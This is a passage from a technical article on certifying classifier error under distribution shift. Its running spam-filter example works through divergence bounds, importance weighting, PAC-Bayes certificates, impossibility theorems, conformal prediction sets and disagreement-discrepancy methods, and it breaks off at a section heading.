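With the growing share of Spanish mail, the filter's error rate rises from 3.4% to 9%, so it should misclassify about 27 of the 300 messages. With 27 mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error rate to 17.8%. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to 13.6%, the error rate at which 27 or fewer mistakes would have a 1% chance. The limits calculated from the shift are higher, at 23.4% using total variation and 30.2% using the KL divergence, even if the company knows both the shift and the source error rate exactly.

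A divergence bound can still help when labels are scarce or there are many models. With 100 labelled messages, the Hoeffding limit would be about 24%, slightly above the total variation limit. The Hoeffding term of 0.088 applies to one filter chosen before the test, and it rises to 0.139 if the company uses the same 300 messages to pick the best of 1,000 filters. A limit on total variation covers every filter, including those the company trains later.

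The test also doesn't measure performance on mail that arrives after the sample is taken. If the company has reason to believe that next quarter's mail will stay within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the tested mail, it can add 0.02 to the limit. Finally, some labels arrive too late to be useful. For example, a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Unlabelled mail can make a small test more precise. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, study a method that uses a second model to predict the missing labels. These predictions give a predicted loss for the filter on every message, and the company uses them to correct the test result:

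estimate = (average loss on labelled mail) + ω·(average predicted loss on all mail − average predicted loss on labelled mail)

Both averages of the predicted loss have the same expected value, so for a fixed ω the correction adds no bias, even if the second model is poor. With N unlabelled messages and the best ω, the variance is multiplied by 1 − c²·N/(m + N), where c is the correlation between the actual and predicted losses. If c = 0.8, then 300 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled messages give about the same variance as 820 labelled messages alone. The company can't use the filter's own classifications as the predicted labels, because every predicted loss would then be zero.

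This guarantee is asymptotic, so a 99% confidence interval approaches its stated coverage only as the sample sizes grow, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of messages.

### Which measures unlabelled inputs can bound

Without labels, the company has to assume covariate shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Under that assumption, the KL divergence and total variation between the joint distributions of inputs and labels equal those between the input distributions alone. The company can therefore estimate either one from inputs, but it needs an upper bound, because an underestimate invalidates the guarantee.

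No sample gives such a limit on the KL divergence for all distributions. Suppose a procedure takes 10,000 inputs from each year and returns a limit that is correct 95% of the time, whatever P and Q are. If P and Q start out identical and 0.00001 of P's probability then moves to a kind of message that Q never produces, D(P‖Q) becomes infinite. But 10,000 draws from P miss the new kind with probability (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%, and the company then sees the same data as if nothing had changed. Moving even less probability makes the two situations almost impossible to distinguish. To be correct 95% of the time, the procedure must therefore return infinity at least 95% of the time, even when P = Q.

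The Donsker–Varadhan formula doesn't solve this problem, because any particular function, including a trained neural network, gives only a lower limit.

The company can calculate an upper limit if it can narrow down what kind of shift has occurred. Suppose it knows that only the mix of languages has changed, and it observes Spanish shares of 5% and 25% in two samples of 10,000. With 95% confidence, both shares are within 1.5 percentage points of the true values, so D(P‖Q) is at most 0.191 nats. The shift gap is then at most 0.309, compared with a limit of 0.268 if the shares were known exactly.

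For continuous inputs, a sample may not provide an upper bound below 1 on total variation. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, divide that interval into a trillion equal cells, and let Q be uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. Then TV(P,Q) is 0.5. With 10,000 draws from each distribution, it is very unlikely that any two draws fall in the same cell, so the samples look as if both came from P.

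The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is a maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions, and the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, so the distance between two samples is, on average, at least the distance between their distributions. If no two inputs are more than D apart, replacing one of n inputs changes the sample distance by at most D/n, and McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

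W₁(P,Q) ≤ W₁(sample from P, sample from Q) + D·√(ln(1/δ)/n)

With 10,000 inputs from each year and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.017·D. In high dimensions, the sample distance itself shrinks slowly as the samples grow. In d > 2 dimensions, two samples of n inputs from the same distribution are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, up to a constant. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 10,000^(−0.1), or 0.40, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many inputs. If the loss can change by 1 per unit of distance, the company would have to allow for a shift gap of about 0.4 even if nothing had changed.

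Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has an estimation error that doesn't depend on the dimension. It uses a kernel k(x,x′), a function that measures the similarity of two inputs:

MMD(P,Q)² = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2·E[k(X,Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, uses a standard bound on the sampling error. For a kernel with k(x,x) ≤ 1 and n inputs from each distribution, the error is at most (2/√n)·(1 + √(2·ln(2/δ))) with probability 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.074, regardless of how many features the inputs have.

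To turn the MMD into a limit on the shift gap, the company needs to know how smoothly the filter's expected loss varies with the input. A kernel assigns a norm to each function it can represent, and a rougher function has a larger norm. If the expected loss at x is a constant plus a function with norm B, the shift gap is at most B·MMD(P,Q). If the expected loss differs from that sum, but never by more than a, the limit increases by 2a.

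For the mail example, let the kernel be 1 for two messages in the same language group and 0 otherwise. The shares of Spanish and other mail each change by 0.2, so the MMD is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.283. The error rates of 30% and 2% each lie 0.14 from their midpoint, so B is √(0.14² + 0.14²), or 0.198. The product of the MMD and B is 0.056, which equals the true shift gap. Allowing for an error of 0.074 in the MMD raises the limit to 0.071.

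This works because there are only two groups and the company knows the error rate in each. For a classifier with many features, the expected loss can jump at the decision boundary, so B may be very large or infinite. At B = 10, the sampling error alone would add 0.74. Ariq and colleagues warn that fitting a kernel function closely to a sample doesn't prove a limit on a or B for the whole distribution.

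### Training a classifier to detect the shift

The company can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, which requires no spam labels. Its balanced accuracy a is the average of its accuracy on old mail and its accuracy on new mail. If A is the set of messages that it classifies as new, then

2a − 1 = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P,Q)

For example, a classifier that labels every Spanish message as new and everything else as old correctly labels 25% of new mail and 95% of old mail. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60, so the total variation distance is at least 0.20, and in this case it is exactly 0.20.

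The company has to measure the classifier's accuracy on messages not used to train it. With 1,000 such messages from each year, an observed accuracy of 0.60 shows with 95% confidence that the total variation distance is at least 0.145. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in either direction is then at least 2 × 0.145², or 0.042 nats. The bound of 0.145 would refute a vendor's claim that the total variation distance was at most 0.1.

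A balanced accuracy of 0.50 doesn't prove that the shift is small, because the classifier may have failed to find it. No classifier trained on 10,000 examples could detect the shift between the trillion cells. High accuracy doesn't prove that the filter has become worse, either. If every new message carries a new footer, the classifier can reach a balanced accuracy of 1 even though the filter ignores the footer.

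The company can in principle obtain an upper limit on disc₂, but only if it finds the best classifier among the possible disagreements between two models. A good but suboptimal classifier may give an estimate that is too low.

### Testing on weighted source examples

Under covariate shift, the company can also test the filter for Q on labelled source data, using the same weights as in training, r(x) = q(x)/p(x). Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how the precision of this test depends on the second moment of the weights, E_P[r²]. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights of at most M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

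L_Q(w) ≤ (weighted loss) + √(2·E_P[r²]·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n)

If the weights have no upper limit but their second moment is finite, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri obtain a slower rate of n^(−3/8).

The main error term depends on the effective sample size, n/E_P[r²]. If E_P[r²] is 50, for example, 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of 200. The usual estimate from a given set of weights is (Σᵢrᵢ)²/Σᵢrᵢ².

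The second moment of the importance weights equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P), and it can grow quickly with the number of features. If the features are independent and normal with variance 1, and their mean vector shifts by a Euclidean distance d, the second moment is exp(d²). A hundred features that each shift by a fifth of a standard deviation give d² = 4 and a second moment of about 55. A thousand features that each shift by a tenth give d² = 10 and a second moment of about 22,000, so 10,000 examples have an effective sample size below one.

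The weights in the mail example, 5 and 0.79, have a much smaller second moment, 1.84. With 2,000 held-out messages from the first year and 99% confidence, the two error terms total 0.100, so a weighted error rate of 9% gives a limit of 19%. Labelling 300 new messages gave a limit of 13.6% at the same confidence, without assuming covariate shift or using weights.

In practice, the company has to estimate the weights, for example with a two-sample classifier that returns the probability c(x) that a message x is new. If the classifier's training data contain equal numbers of old and new messages, the estimated weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). As in training, errors in the weights can contribute an error as large as the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the estimated weights imply. Without further assumptions, the company cannot prove from any sample that this distance is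 small.

### PAC-Bayes bounds with learned weights

A PAC-Bayes bound allows the company to use its training sample instead of a held-out one. The company chooses a distribution π over models, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training produces another distribution ρ, called the posterior, and the company draws a model from ρ for each prediction. Writing L_P(ρ) and L_S(ρ) for the losses averaged over this draw, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every ρ at once,

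L_P(ρ) ≤ L_S(ρ) + √((D(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2)/(2n − 1))

The divergence D(ρ‖π) increases as training moves the posterior away from the prior.

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, applies this bound to the weighted loss and learns the weights with a neural network. The network is trained to output weights r̂ that minimize ½·E_P[r̂²] − E_Q[r̂]. Since E_Q[r̂] = E_P[r·r̂], this is the same as minimizing the average squared difference between r̂ and the true weights r. Training also forces the learned weights to average 1 and to reproduce the target averages of a few chosen features.

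The first test of the method used a single normal feature whose mean differed by half a standard deviation between the two distributions, with 10,000 examples from each. The root-mean-square error of the learned weights was 0.127 without the constraints and 0.080 with them; the goal was 0.05. For a loss between 0 and 1, an error of 0.080 could change the weighted loss by up to 0.080. Calculating this error required knowing both distributions. The network reproduced the averages that were checked even without the constraints, so matching a few averages didn't prove that the weights were accurate.

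The effective sample size was also misleading. When the mean moved by two standard deviations, the effective sample size was 4.3% of the original with the learned weights and 1.8% with the true weights, because the network had underestimated the largest weights. On real data, two older methods had an effective sample size of about 97% of the original because they had learned nearly constant weights.

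The "anytime" version of the bound holds simultaneously for all sample sizes above a chosen minimum, so a company can check the bound repeatedly as data arrive and stop when it is low enough. Enabe and Provasi divide the sample sizes into ranges that double in length and give each size a share of the allowed failure probability. They claim that the amount this adds to the bound grows like √(ln ln t) for sample size t, but the extra terms inside the root of their theorem grow like ln t. With their settings, a 95% confidence level and no divergence from the prior, the root at 10,000 examples is 0.037 instead of 0.027. They clip the weights at 5, so both numbers must be multiplied by 5 to return to the original scale.

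The real-data tests used phone-marketing records from a Portuguese bank and income records from five pairs of US states. They compared each bound, at a nominal confidence of 95%, with the error rate on held-out target data over ten runs. The fixed-size bound held in every run on three of the state pairs. It held in 40% of the Florida-to-Alaska runs, 30% of the California-to-South Dakota runs, and none of the runs on the bank data, where the share of customers who subscribed rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. The anytime bound is wider and held more often, but on the bank data it held in only 2.5% of the combinations of run and sample size.

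Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to label shift because coverage fell as the change in label proportions grew. This is plausible, but label proportions can also change under covariate shift, and clipping the weights can make the weighted loss too low. The computed bound applies to the loss under the learned weights, so it limits L_Q only if the weights are accurate and covariate shift holds. The experiment can't distinguish a failure of one condition from a failure of the other.

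Another type of PAC-Bayes bound avoids weights by using disagreement between models. On any example, two binary classifiers drawn independently from ρ are either both right, both wrong, or in disagreement, in which case exactly one is wrong. The average error rate is therefore half the disagreement rate plus the probability that both are wrong, called the joint error. The shift gap is half the change in the disagreement rate plus the change in the joint error.

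The disagreement rate is a single average, so the company can estimate it from unlabelled mail without searching over all pairs of models. If two filters disagree on 4% of old mail and 10% of new mail, this part of the shift gap is half the difference, or 0.03. In *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) extend a bound of this type to time series, where successive examples are dependent. They point out that estimating the change in joint error requires target labels. In their forecasting experiments, they guide updates with a related measure instead of the disagreement rate, and that measure is not the exact term in the bound.

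### Deciding whether to adapt

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. Because an update can help or harm, Ariq and colleagues bound the difference L_Q(ρ) − L_Q(h₀), where h₀ is the current model and ρ is the distribution of updated models. The company adopts the update only if the upper bound on this difference is below zero by a chosen margin.

They start with a PAC-Bayes bound on the same difference under P. To account for the shift, their "radial" certificate adds B·MMD(P,Q), where B is now the norm of the difference between the two models' expected losses. The "directional" certificate instead estimates how much, and in which direction, that difference changes from the source inputs to the target inputs.

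The sign matters when an update does worse on old data. Suppose an updated filter lowers the error rate on Spanish mail from 30% to 10% but raises it on other mail from 2% to 6%. Its overall error rate is 2.8 percentage points higher on the first year's mail and 2.0 points lower on the second's. B is 0.170 and the MMD is 0.283, so the shift can change the difference in error rate by up to 4.8 points. The radial certificate adds 4.8 to 2.8, so its bound is an increase of 7.6 points. The directional certificate subtracts 4.8 from 2.8, which gives the actual decrease of 2.0 points.

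That calculation ignores sampling error. With 10,000 inputs from each year, the error in the MMD adds 1.3 points to the upper limit. If the company uses Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 labelled old messages to bound the difference under P, that adds another 2.4 points. The upper limit is then 1.7 points above zero, so the company keeps the old filter even though the update is better.

In a simulation with two possible inputs, Ariq and colleagues tested an update that raised the source loss by 0.576 and lowered the target loss by the same amount. The directional certificate supported the update in all 1,000 runs, while the radial certificate supported it in none. Neither supported a harmful update. With eight possible inputs, the directional certificate supported updates that lowered the loss by 0.800 and 0.401 in every run, but never one that lowered it by 0.098. These simulated improvements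 are much larger than updating a working classifier can usually achieve.

On Covertype, a dataset for classifying forest cover, the certificates rejected every update. In the planned tests, adapting without a certificate after a geographic shift raised the error rate by up to 2.75 percentage points. The rejections prevented this harm, but a rule of never adapting would have done equally well. A direct test with 10,000 target labels found some improvements of less than one percentage point that the certificates missed. For image classifiers, the bound was vacuous, and Ariq and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply to that experiment.

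The certificates also require a limit on how much the labels for given inputs can change, which the company must assume or check with target labels. It needs fewer labels if it checks only inputs on which the old and updated models disagree, because the two models have the same loss on all other inputs. In a simulation where the models disagreed on 1% of target inputs, this reduced the average uncertainty in the labels from ±0.581 to ±0.032. The procedure used 2,000 labels, but Ariq and colleagues had to screen about 200,000 unlabelled inputs to find enough on which the models disagreed.

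### Using known averages of the target data

Sometimes the company has no new messages, only a few facts about them, such as a report from the Madrid office that 25% of the new mail is in Spanish. The company can then use the distribution P* with the smallest KL divergence from P, D(P*‖P), among those that match the facts. If the facts are averages of features φ(x), the weights that turn P into P* are proportional to exp(ξ·φ(x)), with ξ chosen so that the averages match. In the mail example, the only feature is whether a message is in Spanish, so the weights are the same as before and the estimated error rate is 9%.

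In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) study when this estimate is reliable. They take the averages from an unlabelled target sample, but the result also applies if someone else supplies them. If every possible disagreement between two models in the class is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched features, then disc₂(P*,Q) is zero. In that case, for a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, the estimate differs from L_Q(w) by at most λ, the smallest joint error of any single model under P* and Q.

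Matching a few simple averages may not be enough. Amoukou and colleagues consider inputs that are −1 or 1 with equal probability under P*, and −2 or 2 with equal probability under Q. Both distributions have mean zero, but two classifiers with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5 disagree on every input from P* and on none from Q, so disc₂ is 1. For decision trees, Amoukou and colleagues instead divide each feature and the model's predictions into ten bins and match the share of examples in each bin, which only approximates the condition in their theorem.

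The method in Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, requires only a range for each average, not a target sample. In their example, a heart-disease study includes too many older men, and the researchers know only that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. The method reweights the study data so that the average age falls within this range. It then selects the model with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions that also meet this condition and lie within a KL divergence of r from the reweighted data.

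The theorem states that, for a large sample of n source examples, the loss under P* exceeds this worst case with probability at most about exp(−rn). This bound seems too optimistic when a few examples receive much of the weight. In the mail example, Spanish messages make up 5% of the source sample but receive 25% of the weight, and a normal approximation gives a probability of about exp(−rn/4) instead. The company would need to make r about four times as large to get the stated confidence.

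The theorem covers P*, which equals Q only by assumption. If the company knows the averages exactly, the divergence of Q from P splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P*) + D(P*‖P)

In the mail example, the last term is 0.225 nats, so D(Q‖P) is at least 0.225 nats given the reported Spanish share. The share doesn't limit how large D(Q‖P*) can be. D(Q‖P*) would be large if, for example, the new Spanish mail came from a very different group of customers than the old.

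## What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Most methods for unlabelled mail depend on covariate shift. The chain rule for the KL divergence shows what that assumption leaves out. Write P_X and Q_X for the distributions of the inputs alone. Factoring each joint density into p(x)·p(y | x) and averaging the logarithm of the ratio under P gives

D(P‖Q) = D(P_X‖Q_X) + E_P[D(P(y | X)‖Q(y | X))]

The first term compares the input distributions, and the second compares the label distributions at each input, averaged over the source inputs. Under covariate shift, the second term is zero. Without that assumption, it can take any value from zero to infinity while the input distributions stay the same.

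Suppose the newsletter makes up 3% of the mail in both years, and employees mark it as spam 10% of the time in the first year and 90% in the second. The input term is zero and the label term is 0.03 × 0.8 × ln 9, or 0.053 nats. Even a million unlabelled messages from the second year would give no evidence of the change.

### Two worlds with the same data

Even assuming covariate shift is not enough if some target inputs lie where the source has no data. Suppose a share t of the target inputs lies in such a region. Worlds A and B have opposite labels in that region and the same labels as the source everywhere else. Both worlds satisfy covariate shift, which only restricts the labels of inputs that occur under both distributions.

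The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so the model a training procedure returns cannot depend on which world holds. On each input in the region, that model is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates from the region therefore add up to t across the two worlds, and in at least one world it is wrong on a fraction of at least t/2 of all target inputs. For a randomized procedure, the same holds for the expected error rates.

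If a tenth of the new mail is in a language that never occurred before, no training procedure can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however much source mail and unlabelled new mail it uses. The guarantee for a particular filter must be weaker, because that filter could misclassify every message in the new language. If the filter has an error rate of 3.4% under P and the other nine tenths of the mail follow P, a valid upper limit on its error rate must be at least 0.9 × 3.4% + 10%, or 13.1%. The total variation limit is 13.4%, so it can hardly be improved without labels.

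### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use this argument to test three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small disc₂ between the inputs, and a small joint error λ. A small disc₂ and a small λ together are enough for learning, by the bound that adds both to the source error. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either one. If the company assumes covariate shift and only one of the other two, then for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a possible target labelling for which the error rate is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

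The construction for a small disc₂ uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line and threshold models, which predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The source is the 1,000 odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is the 1,000 even-numbered points. Any two threshold models disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, which contains almost equal numbers of odd- and even-numbered points, so disc₂ is 0.001. No point occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are.

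Suppose the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. For any training data, the model's error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. One of the cases must therefore give an error rate of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2 over the training sample. λ is 0 when the target labels are all 0 and 1 when they are all 1.

To make λ small, the construction spreads the source inputs over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, at points that never occur in the source, and their labels are again either all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the model that always predicts 1 has a source error of 2% and no target error. If they are all 0, the model that predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it has a source error of 1% and no target error. So λ is at most 0.02 in both cases,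 but disc₂ is 0.99. A small λ guarantees that some threshold has a low error on both distributions, but the learner can't tell which one.

The same example shows the risk in weighting the source data. Ordinary training selects the cut-off at 0.97 because its source error is 1%, compared with 2% for the model that always predicts 1. Weighting the source data to resemble the target leaves only examples above 0.99, which have label 1, so training selects the model that always predicts 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

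Nobody expects the labels of real mail to alternate between neighbouring points, but covariate shift allows it, so ruling it out takes a further assumption. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, and with a small model class that contains a perfect target model, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target data.

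### Why the joint error needs target labels

In the example with odd and even points, λ is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, although the observable data are the same. An upper bound on λ that is valid in both worlds must be at least 1, so it gives no information.

Changing the data or the features to reduce disc₂ doesn't solve this problem. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that weighting the source data so that its inputs better match the target's can increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and the company cannot observe the increase. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample for methods that learn features with similar distributions under P and Q. The feature distributions match and the source error is small, but the distribution of features within each class has changed, so the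 model fails on the target.

With labelled mail from both years, the company could bound λ by testing any single filter on each year's mail and adding the two error rates. But the new year's labels would also let it test the deployed filter directly, without needing λ or disc₂. Without those labels, the company has to assume that λ is small, meaning that one filter could do well in both years.

### Prediction sets without labels

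A classifier's uncertainty can be represented by a set of possible labels. The usual guarantee, called coverage, is that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. Source labels can be used to calibrate these sets if the calibration and deployment data have the same distribution.

Without target labels or further assumptions, the sets become nearly useless. In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) proves that with K possible labels, the worst-case average size of a valid set is at least (1 − α)·K. The two-world argument, extended to K worlds, shows why. In world k, every target input has label k. The rule receives the same data in every world, so it must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, and summing these probabilities gives the bound. With ten labels and 90% coverage, the worst-case average is at least nine labels. A rule that returns all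 ten labels 90% of the time and none otherwise, regardless of the input, also averages nine.

Doula's workaround applies when a company replaces a sensor and can record unlabelled pairs of old and new readings of the same objects. A model learns to convert old readings into new ones, which turns old labelled data into labelled data for the new sensor. To correct for imperfect conversion, the method compares how uncertain the classifier is on converted and real readings, and lowers α by an upper bound on the difference. With 10,000 readings of each kind and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error alone is 0.030, so 90% coverage requires calibrating for 93%. The guarantee also assumes that the change in the classifier's uncertainty limits the change in how well it scores the correct labels, up to an error ε, an assumption that can't be checked without target labels.

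The problem remains if the company wants 90% coverage within every class. Suppose a batch of new mail looks unlike phishing to the classifier, but some of it may still be phishing. A rule without target labels has to include the phishing label often enough to cover that possibility, which makes its sets unnecessarily large if none of the mail is phishing. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general version of this result and calculate how many target labels would remove the problem. For ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their method needs at least 57 labelled examples per class before it can leave a class out of a set. Estimating the score thresholds to within ε takes on the order of ln K/ε² labels per class. They note that the impossibility result doesn't rule out guarantees under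 covariate shift, label shift or other assumptions that link P to Q.

### Searching for a plausible worst case

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with an assumption about the one model the company wants to deploy. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models as

Δ(w,w′) = Pr_Q[w(X) ≠ w′(X)] − Pr_P[w(X) ≠ w′(X)]

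If the correct label is a fixed function y* of the input, then L_Q(w) = L_P(w) + Δ(w,y*). The company doesn't know y* on the new mail, but it can train a critic, a second classifier w′ that agrees with w on source inputs and disagrees with it on target inputs as much as possible. This approach assumes that Δ(w,y*) ≤ Δ(w,w′), meaning that the filter's error increases no more from source to target under the true labels than it would under the critic's labels.

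In their procedure, the critic is a linear classifier that uses either the features or the output scores of the trained network, which stays fixed. They train it with several starting points and settings, keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data, and calculate the bound. With n_P source examples and n_Q target inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_Q(w) ≤ (average source loss) + (observed discrepancy) + √((n_P + 4n_Q)·ln(1/δ)/(2·n_P·n_Q))

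Suppose the filter's source error rate is 3.4%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old mail and 12% of new mail. With 10,000 held-out messages from each year and 99% confidence, the last term is 0.034 and the limit is 16.8%.

The result depends on how flexible the critic is. If the critic could be any function, the largest discrepancy would equal the total variation distance between the input distributions, and the assumption would always hold for a fixed y*. A linear critic gives a smaller limit but may underestimate the error that the true labels could produce. In the example with odd and even points, no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.001, although the true discrepancy is 1 in one world. In the example where all target inputs lie above 0.99, the critic that always predicts 1 has a discrepancy of 0.97 from the model with its cut-off at 0.97. The limit on that model's error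 is then 98%, so the company would know not to rely on it.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with a permitted failure rate of 1%. The table shows how often the limit was valid and how far it was from the true error on average. It separates out domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart. The last row shows a competing method, Confidence Optimal Transport, which estimates the error without trying to bound it.

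| Method | Valid, other training | Average distance | Valid, domain-adversarial training | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 0.281 | 100% | 0.192 |
| Critic on output scores | 98.9% | 0.150 | 75.0% | 0.094 |
| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.083 | 41.7% | 0.064 |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 25.6% | 0.069 | 18.3% | 0.081 |

Rosenfeld and Garg expected the failures under domain-adversarial training before running the tests. The method removes differences between training and deployment data that a critic could use, which lowers the largest discrepancy without necessarily lowering the true error.

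The results are weaker evidence for a new deployment than the 98.9% suggests. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the company can't verify it without labels. They chose output scores over features after finding that the bounds became tighter and still held. When they restricted the critic to too few features, the bounds failed. They could tell whether the bounds held because the benchmarks had labels, but a company with only unlabelled mail couldn't check this.

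Training a critic requires a smooth loss instead of a count of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss may not maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. With ten classes, the critic that minimizes the loss agrees with the model on inputs whose source density is between about 0.56 and 1 times their target density, although the best critic would disagree there. The resulting discrepancy is too small, so the limit on the error may be too low.

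Marchant and colleagues propose a loss without this defect, −ln(1 − s), where s is the probability the critic gives to the model's own prediction. Training the critic with this loss produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than permitted when the permitted failure rate was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check left out domain-adversarial models, which the replication included. When Marchant and colleagues chose target data to make the bound fail, their loss still produced the largest discrepancy most often, but they acknowledge that the assumption behind the bound may not hold, a problem that a better search can't fix.

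### Allowing the learner to refuse

Another approach is to let the learner refuse to return a model when it can't establish that the target inputs are similar enough. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed this framework. The learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs and either returns a model or rejects. In the standard version for imperfect labels, two statements hold with high probability. If the learner accepts, then

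L_Q(W) ≤ λ + L_P(w_P) + ε

where w_P is the best model for P in the class. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept. The second condition prevents it from meeting the first by always refusing.

The framework also addresses computing time. Computing measures such as disc₂ requires a search over models that can be impractical. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out that distance-based bounds then give a polynomial-time learner no guarantee without strong assumptions about the target distribution. A testable learner can instead compare averages under P and Q, such as the average of the model's prediction multiplied by a product of a few features.

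This works when each model in the class has two low-degree polynomials, one always above it and one always below, that closely approximate it on the source inputs. If the averages of the relevant products match between the source and target inputs, both with and without the model's prediction as a factor, the polynomials stay close on the target inputs too. The model's disagreement with each other model in the class is then almost the same under P and Q, which limits the shift without a search over the class.

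For linear classifiers on d Gaussian features, the known method takes time d^(Õ(1/ε²)), where Õ omits constants and logarithms. For intersections of k such classifiers, the exponent is Õ(k⁶/ε²). These times are polynomial in d for a fixed accuracy, but at ε = 0.1 the factor 1/ε² in the exponent is already 100. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan give a more efficient learner for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, when the source inputs have a known log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian. Its guarantee is O(λ) + ε, which multiplies λ by a constant. None of these results covers a large neural network trained on ordinary mail.

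The guarantee is also loose when nothing shifts, because λ counts the best filter's error rate twice and L_P(w_P) adds it a third time. If that error rate is 3%, the limit is 9% plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the term L_P(w_P) by training for a different objective, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(w) = sup_f {Pr_Q[w(X) ≠ f(X)] − L_P(f)}

where f runs over the models in the class. Suppose another filter has a source error rate of 4% and disagrees with the deployed filter on 9% of new mail. The SMAE is then at least 0.05. Calculating it requires source labels and target inputs, but no target labels.

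Let f* be the model that attains λ. As in the proof of the bound with disc₂, L_Q(w) is at most L_Q(f*) plus the rate at which the two models disagree under Q. That rate is at most SMAE(w) + L_P(f*), so

L_Q(w) ≤ SMAE(w) + L_Q(f*) + L_P(f*) = SMAE(w) + λ

A learner that accepts only if SMAE is at most ε therefore guarantees λ + ε, or 6% plus ε for the filter above. Stavropoulos shows that the known running times still apply, though the learner may have to return a randomized model. He also proves that for linear classifiers on Gaussian features, the broad family of algorithms that work from approximate averages of the data needs time d^(Ω(1/ε)). The exponent therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

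A small SMAE rules out only one of the two failures in the impossibility theorems. When all target inputs lie above 0.99, the two thresholds with source errors of 1% and 2% disagree on every target input. Any model must disagree with at least one of them on at least half of the target inputs, so its SMAE is at least 0.485 and the learner refuses. In the example with odd and even points, the model that always predicts 0 has an SMAE of almost zero, so the learner accepts it even in the world where every prediction is wrong. The guarantee still holds there because λ is 1.

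### Assuming that few features matter

An assumption about which features determine the label may be easier to defend than a number for λ. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider labels that depend on at most k of n features. Suppose the class contains the true rule and the learned model also uses at most k features. Then a sample size that grows like k·ln n, plus a term for the complexity of the class, is enough for a small target error, provided the features that the model or the true rule uses have the same joint distribution under P and Q. The other features can change arbitrarily, even if that makes the total variation distance 1.

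The company can check which features its own model uses, but it doesn't know which features the true rule uses. It also isn't enough for the deployment data to match the training data only on the true rule's features. Suppose every training photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top-left corner. A model that swaps its answers when that pixel is yellow fits the training data perfectly but fails on new photographs with a yellow pixel. This model uses one more feature than necessary, so limiting the number of features can exclude it.

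### Redefining concept shift

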